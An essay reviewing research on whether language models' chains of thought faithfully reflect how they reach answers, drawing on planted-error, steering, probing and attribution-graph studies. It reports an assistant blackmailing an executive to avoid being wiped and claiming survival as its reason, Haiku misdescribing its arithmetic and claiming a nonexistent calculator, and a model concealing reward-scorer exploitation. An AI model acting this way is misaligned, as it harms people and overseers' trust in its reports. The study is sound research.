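Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, found that training can produce either kind of model. They trained small models on short sums such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97 (so −1 becomes 96), and replaced the first number in some of the middle steps with a random one. When few middle steps were wrong, the models learned to work out the answer from the middle step, and changing that step changed the answer. Above a certain level of error, the models learned to work out the answer directly from the question, and changing the middle step made little difference.

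When the data had no errors, either method would have given a perfect score, but the models still learned to use the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the middle step leaves only one operation to do. Some models went through a mixed stage in which they became less certain of their answers. A similar conflict between the question and an unreliable record might explain why Kambhampati's models did worst on mixed data, though nobody seems to have tested this.

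These models are tiny, and the mazes are very different from what people ask of current systems. Quanta Magazine reported that every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative results, especially those from small open models, may not carry over to the latest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that Apple's well-known results on the failures of reasoning models came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. He was addressing whether models can solve certain problems, not whether the meaning of their chains of thought matters, but he also insisted that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would".

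Outsiders can't check this by editing the chains, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish them in raw form. For its proof about unit distances, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning. The doubt about small models therefore gives outsiders no evidence that the chains of the best models would pass these tests. For open reasoning models, Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 paper by Weiyan Shi and others in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions, though many other steps did have an effect.

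### When ignoring a mistake is good reasoning

Nostalgebraist has a more basic objection to planting mistakes. Imagine that an experimenter asks you which language people in Paris mostly speak, and then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The experimenter then hands back control in time for you to answer. If you say "French", you contradict your own words, and the experimenter records that your reasoning was unfaithful. But "French" is the correct answer, and you would never have made the claim about Italian yourself.

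In this example, you form your decision soundly, because you understand the planted sentence, see that it is false, and give it no weight. A model that always followed its chain of thought would repeat any error a tester put there. If the objection is right, larger models may have seemed less faithful simply because they can already answer more questions correctly, and so have more occasions to reject a mistake. Lanham and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation.

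Despite this objection, a planted mistake that changes the answer still proves that the text had an effect. The objection matters when the answer stays the same, because the model may have ignored the mistake or may have read and rejected it. A tester could try to distinguish these cases by planting a false statement that the model cannot check, such as an invented measurement, and changing it everywhere it appears.

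Planted text may also fail because it doesn't sound like the model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this on scenarios in which a company's AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The assistant sometimes blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences into its chain of thought that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that they wrote, or took from another model or another context, had little effect on how often the assistant chose blackmail.

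Macar and colleagues then had the model produce many continuations at the same point and kept those with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. They conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a chain of thought influences a decision.

Relevance may confound this comparison, because a sentence that the model produces on the spot may fit its current plan more closely and so have more effect. In the lines immediately after the insertion, handwritten sentences shifted the blackmail plan almost as often as the model's own (64.7% against 67.4%), but they more often had no visible effect (24.5% against 11.4%).

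The same method can test a reason that the model gave. Some chains of thought included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these statements and resampled the rest until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed the blackmail decision, whereas removing sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Survival was therefore probably not the model's reason for blackmail, and the statement looks like a misreport. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, because self-preservation might influence the model without appearing in the text.

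### An edit that changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, a task simple enough to follow digit by digit. They put its reasoning for 256 problems into a standard form. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, and 541 + 5 = 546. The sum then appears twice more before the final answer.

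In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the model's written reasoning and looked at what it wrote next. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that is using that step should write 641. On average over five steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. They infer that in those cases the model had reached its answer independently of the written reasoning, but it could also have recalculated the sum from the numbers still in the text.

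In the second experiment, the researchers planted an error in the model's written reasoning and let the model finish. Two of the researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | Example | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected it openly | Questions 112 + 100 = 812, then writes 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed it to a wrong answer | Gives 827 for 252 + 175 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
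| Recovered by adding an odd step | Turns 252 + 500 into 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Overrode it at the end | Reaches 601, then gives the sum as 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues count open corrections and followed errors as signs of reasoning, and the other two as signs of justification, in which the model bends its steps towards an answer that it already has. On this reading, 46 of the 60 hand-labelled chains look like reasoning. Yet 58 of the 60 ended with the original answer, so a test that looked only at whether the answer changed would have judged almost all of them unfaithful. (The 60 chains came from only five sums, so the exact percentages are rough.)

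An open correction isn't conclusive either, because the model could write "wait" and fix the line for two reasons. It might have noticed that the addition was wrong, or it might have already had the final sum and seen that the planted number wouldn't lead there. In the second case, the correction would look like checking, but the model would be fitting the steps to the answer.

The remaining experiments test whether planting an error changes how the model works. Kang and colleagues studied the step 511 + 30 = 541. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and they altered its activations at one layer at a time instead of altering the written digit. When they did this between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly gave the sum that matched the altered number, but at earlier or later layers it mostly gave the original sum.

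Late changes may fail because the model has already passed the number on to where it needs it. To explain why early changes also fail, Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect a conflict in the text, and that the model then relies less on the suspect number. On this account, a change in the middle layers works because it comes too late for this check but early enough to affect the sum.

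The fourth experiment tested this by controlling the model's attention patterns, which set how much information it draws from each earlier token. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other additions that contained no errors. They then planted errors in the 256 problems and forced the model to use the recorded patterns. As a control, they did the same with patterns from 20 additions that contained errors.

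| Attention while reading the altered number | Model gives the sum that matches it |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from runs with errors | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from runs without errors | 73.3% |

The control matters because forcing any borrowed pattern on a model might confuse it. The control pattern, taken from runs with errors, produced nearly the same behaviour as free attention, so confusion alone can't explain the jump to 73.3%. The model seems to rely on the written number much more when nothing is wrong than after someone has tampered with it, so the edit changed the dependence it was supposed to measure.

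The number 511 appears twice in the chain, once as the result of the first sum and once at the start of the next. When the researchers changed only the first copy, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time. It did so 21.1% of the time when they changed only the second, and every time when they changed both. The copies always agree in an ordinary chain, so the low rates measure how the model responds to a contradiction it would rarely meet.

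The rate of 100% is also good evidence about how the answer was formed, because the model wrote the sum that followed from the altered number. A reaction to the mere presence of a number would not produce that sum. Checking for the particular new answer that an edit implies is therefore a better test of whether meaning matters than counting any change as a success.

A low rate could be mistaken for evidence of a misreport, because the chain presents 541 as coming from 511 and the edit suggests that it did not. But removing one cause can activate another that had been inactive, as with the substitute pitcher in Turri's example. Kang and colleagues also cite work by Makelov and colleagues on the opposite error, in which altering a representation activates a normally dormant pathway and makes an unused factor look important.

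Forcing an attention pattern is itself an intervention, so 73.3% isn't simply the natural rate. The borrowed pattern may stop the model from comparing the two copies, which it would otherwise do. For the step that copies the finished sum, patterns borrowed from either kind of run made the model follow the edit less often, perhaps because they damaged the mechanism. Kang and colleagues also subtracted an activation direction that earlier work had linked with backtracking, using it as a stand-in for doubt. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, but they consider the result inconclusive because the direction was on average no stronger for altered numbers than for normal ones.

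The model can probably also do this task without writing anything. On a harder problem, it might have no other source for the right number and would then have to use the one in the written reasoning. Another model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, followed edits considerably more often, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its heavy training on mathematics.

### Splitting a step's dependence on earlier text

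In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) hide parts of the chain instead of falsifying them. They measure how much each step depends on the earlier steps that support it, and how much on the rest of the chain. They first have a capable language model read the chain and identify each step's stated support, which is a minimal set of earlier steps from which the step follows, given the question.

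They then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the step when it can see all the earlier steps, only the stated support, or just the question. To measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), which is the sum of P × log(P / Q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when P and Q are the same. For each step,

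D₁ = KL(P given all earlier steps ‖ P given the stated support)

D₂ = KL(P given the stated support ‖ P given the question only)

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

D₂ is the part of the dependence that the stated support explains, and D₁ is the remainder. Liu and colleagues add up D₁ and D₂ over the tokens of a step, treating the final answer as one more step. To score the whole chain, they add them up over all steps before dividing.

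Suppose, using invented numbers for the triangle problem, that the model gives "30" a probability of 10% from the question alone, 80% when it is also given the sides it has to add, and 90% with the whole chain. If we treat everything other than "30" as a single alternative, D₁ is about 0.04, D₂ is about 1.36, and the unfaithfulness score is about 0.03. If adding the sides had raised the probability only to 50%, the score would be about 0.42, because much more of the model's confidence would have come from other parts of the chain.

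On three sets of questions, Qwen3-30B's average scores were 0.03 to 0.05 for final answers and 0.18 to 0.26 for whole chains. To check whether the measure responds to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues told the model that an expert endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. The score for the answer rose on all three sets, including from 0.029 to 0.062 on one set of mathematics problems. When they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, the score for the whole chain rose, most clearly on questions that combine several facts (from 0.26 to 0.33).

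A large remainder could result from either failure. The model might decide partly because of a good consideration in an early step but present its conclusion as following from other steps. The decision may then be soundly formed, and the fault is in the account, which omits part of the basis or names the wrong one. Alternatively, an early step might contain a relevant reason that sways the conclusion only because one of its words keeps recurring. The fault is then in how the decision formed. D₁ would be large in both cases because it measures how much the other text matters but not in what way.

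It could also be large because the measure covers every token of a step, and so picks up earlier text that affects only the model's phrasing. That may be part of why whole chains score so much higher than final answers, which leave less room for variation in style.

A small remainder doesn't rule out a deviantly formed decision or a misreported reason either. If a trigger word is inside the stated support, its influence counts towards D₂ as though it were proper support, so the deviant pharmacy assistant could get an excellent score. The measure also can't detect when the model takes its answer directly from the question, because the question is present in all three comparisons. If the chain adds nothing, D₁ and D₂ are both close to zero, and their ratio means very little.

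Liu and colleagues found that answers with higher scores tended to be less certain (rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets), but found no consistent link between score and correctness. The link with uncertainty might arise partly because extra text more easily shifts a prediction that is not already close to 0 or 100%. The method also relies on another model to identify each step's support, though three models identified largely the same support on one set of problems. To find out whether a large remainder comes from an unstated reason or a stray word, a tester would still have to edit the text that produces it, changing its meaning and wording separately.

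## Measurements inside the model

Editing the text shows what an answer depends on, but researchers must still infer how a reason leads to the answer. With access to the model's activations, they can examine this more directly. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that predicts something about a run (such as the final answer) from the activations at one point. It tests whether the activations contain some information, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this is independent of whether the model uses that information. Steering tests for use. Researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations to push them towards one answer, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. An attribution graph maps the internal features that contributed to one token and how they influenced each other.

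Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A model's units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the team built a replacement that imitates part of the model using 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea. They traced which features contributed to a token, grouped related features by hand, and tested the resulting account by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

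For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. As it does so, features for Texas become active. When the team replaced them with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Because the answer changed to California's capital, this is strong evidence that Haiku used the state to find the capital. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If Haiku had explained that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, its explanation would have been true but would have left out this direct path.

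### A sum done one way and described another

When a user asked Haiku for only the answer to 36 + 59, it ran two computations in parallel. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get an approximate sum near 92. The other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Haiku combined the two results and answered 95. When the user then asked how it had got that answer, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

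The answer itself looks soundly formed, because it depends on the values of the digits. Haiku also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 in quite different texts, such as a list of citations where it has to work out that a journal volume appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should.

Barez and colleagues class this misreport as merely incomplete, and they allow a faithful explanation to be an idealised model of the computation. But even an idealised model has to predict correctly what would happen if part of the process changed. Suppose researchers replaced the last-digit feature with one for adding 1 and 2. If Haiku carried digits, it would write 3, carry nothing, and get 83. If it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3, it would get 93. An answer of 93 would show that the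 carrying explanation is false, not just simplified.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a separate process. Training did not have to make the explanations match the method, so a mismatch does not mean Haiku was hiding anything.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Haiku also worked backwards from a user's hint on a trigonometry problem. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) According to the attribution graph, Haiku had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it would multiply by next.

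Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the team changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, Haiku always calculated it correctly whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. When the cosine problem came without a suggestion, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

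The written reasoning presents the answer as calculated from 0.8, but the model derived 0.8 from the answer. An experiment that edited only the text could easily miss this misreport. Since 0.8 × 5 is 4, changing 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the answer to 3, and it would then look as if the model had used this step to reach its original answer.

It is harder to say how the decision formed. If Haiku treated the user's claim as evidence, working backwards was a reasonable way to find out what the cosine would have to be. If Haiku would have gone along with any number, the claim acted as a cue. But the user's working out the answer by hand was also a reason to believe it. In that case, a reason caused the decision it supported without being weighed as evidence, which is deviant formation, and the case would involve both a deviantly formed decision and a misreported reason.

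Changing the suggested number can't settle this, because Haiku would follow the new number either way. As with the professor's hint, testers would have to vary the strength of the evidence, for instance by having the user say that the 4 was a wild guess. The square root case is only weak evidence, because a model that weighs evidence should use its own calculation when it can do one, but a model that uses suggestions only to fill gaps might do the same. The graph also can't explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

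Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing for deviant formation. A trick prompt asked Haiku to spell "bomb" from the initials of other words and say how to make one, and Haiku began to comply before it refused. When the team activated a feature for making a bomb while Haiku was on that word, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond more generally to the word "bomb" raised the chance of a refusal only from almost nothing to 6%. So Haiku's refusal, unlike the deviant pharmacy assistant's, seems to depend on more than a trigger word. However, the team had to activate the bomb-making feature at ten times its normal strength, so the result may not reflect how Haiku ordinarily comes to refuse.

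Graphs can also reveal a basis for an answer that a model has learned not to mention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to please the flawed scoring systems used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, because it had learned that the scorers supposedly liked chocolate in recipes. Features for the scorers' preferences contributed to this answer, but stronger paths led to it directly from features for recipes, as if by habit. Suppressing the features for the scorers' preferences still changed the answer to "vegetables". An explanation that mentioned only those preferences would therefore have been true but incomplete.

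### Reading an answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Kyle Cox and colleagues looked for pre-committed answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

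The researchers recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began its reasoning. They averaged these over 500 training questions for each task, separately for runs that ended in yes and runs that ended in no:

w = average activation before a "yes" − average activation before a "no".

For each of 500 new questions, the probe's score was the cosine of the angle between the activation and w. AUC, the measure of the probe's success, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each range in the table covers the five models. The last two columns give the share of originally correct answers that changed when the researchers replaced the chain of thought.

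| Task | Probe AUC | Change in accuracy from writing a chain (points) | Changed when dots replaced the chain | Changed when a misleading chain replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

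The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the chain raised one model's accuracy by 24 points. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out much of the answer to this task while writing. That seems right, although the answer might also have already been present in a form the probes couldn't read.

The anachronism results suggest that "pre-committed" is too strong. The probes predicted the coming answer almost perfectly, yet a misleading chain changed more than half the answers in every model. The paper describes such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. If deciding means settling an open question, a model in this state may have only a strong inclination.

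To test whether the inclination affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding α × w to the activations at every token after the prompt. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction, towards yes or no. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. The push along w flipped more answers than the random push in every case. The gap was widest for the two largest models, where random pushes flipped few answers. In the smaller models, strong random pushes also flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if the pushes had reduced the models to guessing.

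### Arguments for an answer that researchers imposed

When steering made a model answer wrongly, its written reasoning tended to contain one of two errors, or both. Sometimes the model invented a false premise that supported the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases the premises were true but didn't support the conclusion, an error called non-entailment. One model, judging the statement "Limes is the cheapest", correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, then called the statement implausible.

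OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sorted the chains by fault. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation (false premises), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises), and 108 as both. It found no fault in the other 5. When it sorted the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. Examples with only one fault are therefore not typical, since more than half the chains in the sample had both.

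In cases of non-entailment, the written reasons favour the opposite answer, so they can't be the basis for the answer the model gave. A careful reader can at least notice this mismatch. Cox and colleagues take it as evidence that the answer can bypass the chain of thought. However, they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed it directly into writing "No".

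Confabulation is harder to spot and to interpret. The model may have chosen the answer and then made up a premise to fit, in which case its reasoning misreports the basis for the answer. Or the push may have altered what the model recalled about Messi, and the model then reasoned honestly from a false belief. Cox and colleagues argue that the false premises match the imposed conclusion too closely to come from a general breakdown of reasoning. A simple test would be to ask the model, under the same push, which sport Messi plays, without asking about plausibility. If it answers "football", it probably invented the premise to justify its earlier answer.

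On GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason before answering, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Steering worked better on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026). The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a program that acts for the user. Before they wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of questions. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

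In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it still recognised that the tool was for adjusting the volume, but it gave no weight to this good reason against using the tool and decided that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Steering flipped more of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned first. On one set of questions, steering towards calling a tool flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The written reasoning may have carried the effect of the steering forward, much as it can carry the influence of a cue. But the researchers steered the model at every token, and a model that reasons first writes many more tokens, so it was also steered more times.

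### Early is not the same as badly based

A model reads the whole question before it writes anything, and it can weigh the relevant considerations while reading. An early answer therefore doesn't show that the model decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of a model correctly giving the main reason for a decision after making it. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which other symptom to ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, and only then explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were already active before Haiku answered, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to activating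 them. When the team suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct problems that it had also been considering.

In another case, Haiku's explanation was equally fluent but had much weaker support. A man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku advised asking about chest pain, explaining that chest pain could be a sign of a heart attack or related conditions. Features for those conditions were active, but the symptoms contributed only weakly to their activation, and the team could not tell whether Haiku had compared the possible diagnoses.

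A late decision can also be a bad one. The sound pharmacy assistant might decide to refuse while reading the patient's file, before writing anything. The deviant assistant might decide only when it writes the word "warfarin". A probe would then find an answer earlier in the sound assistant than in the deviant one.

A probe may predict a decision by detecting something other than the decision. Whether to call a tool depends largely on whether a suitable tool is available, so a probe could predict the call by detecting that the tool matches the request. It would then be detecting the model's reason for the call, and a good reason, rather than the decision. Cox and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own probes, which may respond to general concepts such as "implausible" rather than to anything like "my answer is no". For example, one of their probe directions for anachronisms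 was linked with the word "impossible".

Researchers could train a probe to predict refusals, then edit the patient's file in the pharmacy case and read the probe before the assistant writes anything. If the probe's prediction changes when the file states that the patient does not take warfarin, and stays the same when the file lists "Coumadin" instead of "warfarin", the assistant's early inclination follows the meaning of the note. They could then steer along the probe's direction to check whether the inclination affects what the assistant does.

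It is also difficult to establish when a decision forms. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, warn that a probe may pick up the word the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and used runs in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before it named the right one. Just before the model wrote the wrong candidate's name, one probe identified that name 97% of the time. Another probe identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. If the next name had also been the final answer, a successful probe would have looked like evidence that the model had decided.

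This is less of a worry for probes that Cox and colleagues read at the colon, because the words after it begin the reasoning and do not normally give the answer. Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, using a different kind of probe, which read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They could not say whether the model, the questions or the probe caused the difference.

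Late probes may also pick up information copied from the explanation the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026) raises this problem in a study of models that can decline to act. It reports that until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a model's decision was hardly more predictable from its activations than from the text alone (AUC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63). At the end of the reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.976. The paper concludes that the decision forms late, but because of the possible copying, agreement between the late activations and the explanation doesn't show that the stated reason was there beforehand.

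### A detector that compares steps with circuits

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, from May 2026, Xu Shen and colleagues try to automate the comparison between written reasoning and internal computation. Their detector picks out the most informative tokens in each sentence of a chain and traces a small attribution graph for them. It then builds two networks with one node per sentence. One network comes from the attribution graphs, and the other from the model's average activations over each sentence. After matching the two networks as closely as possible, it calculates

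score = α × (mismatch between links) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between contents),

where α sets the balance. A high score counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

On chains from Llama-3.1-8B, the detector agreed with human labels 69 to 78% of the time across four sets of questions. A language model that read only the text agreed with them 53 to 74% of the time. The detector's score has two parts, the mismatches described earlier that correlate with post-hoc reasoning and spurious chains. The training labels marked only whether a chain was faithful, so training did not directly teach the detector to separate those two types. Still, a correlation of about 0.6 accounts for only a little over a third of the variation, too little to diagnose a single chain.

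The meaning of a mismatch is also unclear. Both networks come from inside the model, so the detector never directly compares a sentence's content with the cause of the answer. The deviant pharmacy assistant would probably get a low score, because its sentence is about warfarin and its internal computation leads from "warfarin" to a refusal. An early answer based on good reasons could also receive the same post-hoc label as a rationalisation.

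### How far the measurements reach

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation, and the replacement model is an imperfect copy. The cosine experiment was easier than a real audit because the team already suspected what it would find. Suppressing a feature can itself change how a model works, as planted errors did in the addition experiments. In a test on ordinary conversations, tools that only read activations did not help predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

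Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do it for 3 to 61 cents. It found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about. An automatic audit of this kind might therefore have missed the evidence that Haiku did not carry the 1.

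Apart from Haiku, the models in these studies are small, with at most 20 billion parameters. Steering gave poor results on GPT-OSS-20B, so larger reasoning models may not behave like Gemma and Qwen. Companies could run the same measurements on their best models, but outsiders can't without access to the activations.

Even with better tools, researchers would still need reliable labels. A probe for answers can be trained on the answers themselves, which anyone can read. A detector of false explanations needs examples in which somebody already knows the basis of the decision. Shen and colleagues got their labels from people who applied set criteria to the chains of thought. If those people mistook a sound early decision for a rationalisation, the detector would learn the same mistake. Researchers can avoid this by training a basis into a model, like the supposed preference for chocolate, so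 that they know the right label in advance. However, a detector that recognises an implanted basis might still fail on one that a model learned in ordinary training.

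## Self-reports compared with measured decisions

Reliable labels are easier to get when a decision depends on a few factors that researchers can vary. The researchers have a person or model make many choices, estimate from those choices how much each factor counted, and compare the estimate with the person's or model's explanation. Because the estimate doesn't depend on what the person or model says, a gap between the estimate and the explanation is good evidence of a misreport. Psychologists checked people's explanations against measured causes decades before anyone did so with language models.

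### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

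In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. The students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected, so people, like Qwen3-8B after its training, sometimes report an influence that made no difference.

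These results don't tell us how often people misreport their reasons in general. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper about the stockings, makes a more basic criticism. It argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they know the process itself. Suppose a shopper works along the row, grows readier to choose as she goes, and picks the last pair because its knit seems finer. She bases her choice on the knit, though she is wrong that it is finer, and position is only a cause. Her explanation then omits position, much like a chain of thought that leaves out a hint that influenced it. But if she also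 denies that position had any effect, the denial is false.

This defence doesn't work for choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first reported in 2005. They asked people which of two women's faces was more attractive, handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had. They can't have chosen the original face for those features, so these explanations were misreports.

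The wording of an explanation doesn't show whether the person actually made the choice they are explaining. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that reasons for swapped choices did not differ significantly from reasons for real ones in how certain, specific or emotional they were. People may still notice a swap without mentioning it, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of covert detection from behaviour and pupil size.

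People do much better when they have to say how much each of several attributes mattered. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films that differed in nine attributes. They estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute. The correlation between estimated and reported weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44.

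Morris and colleagues also showed people's choices to observers and asked them to work out the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that others can't easily infer from the choices.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some weigh all of them, while others take shortcuts, such as considering only the most important one. Only 35 to 47% correctly identified their whole method, though guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

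### Giving a model preferences and asking about them

Adam Morris also helped adapt this design for language models in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). A model has read a lot about how people choose homes, so it might describe its own preferences correctly just by guessing that they are normal. To prevent this, the researchers gave models preferences that common sense couldn't predict.

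They began with 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples included the options and the preferred choice, but never the weights.

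Next, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

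The reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0.50 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not been trained to have these preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense alone therefore does not explain the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports.

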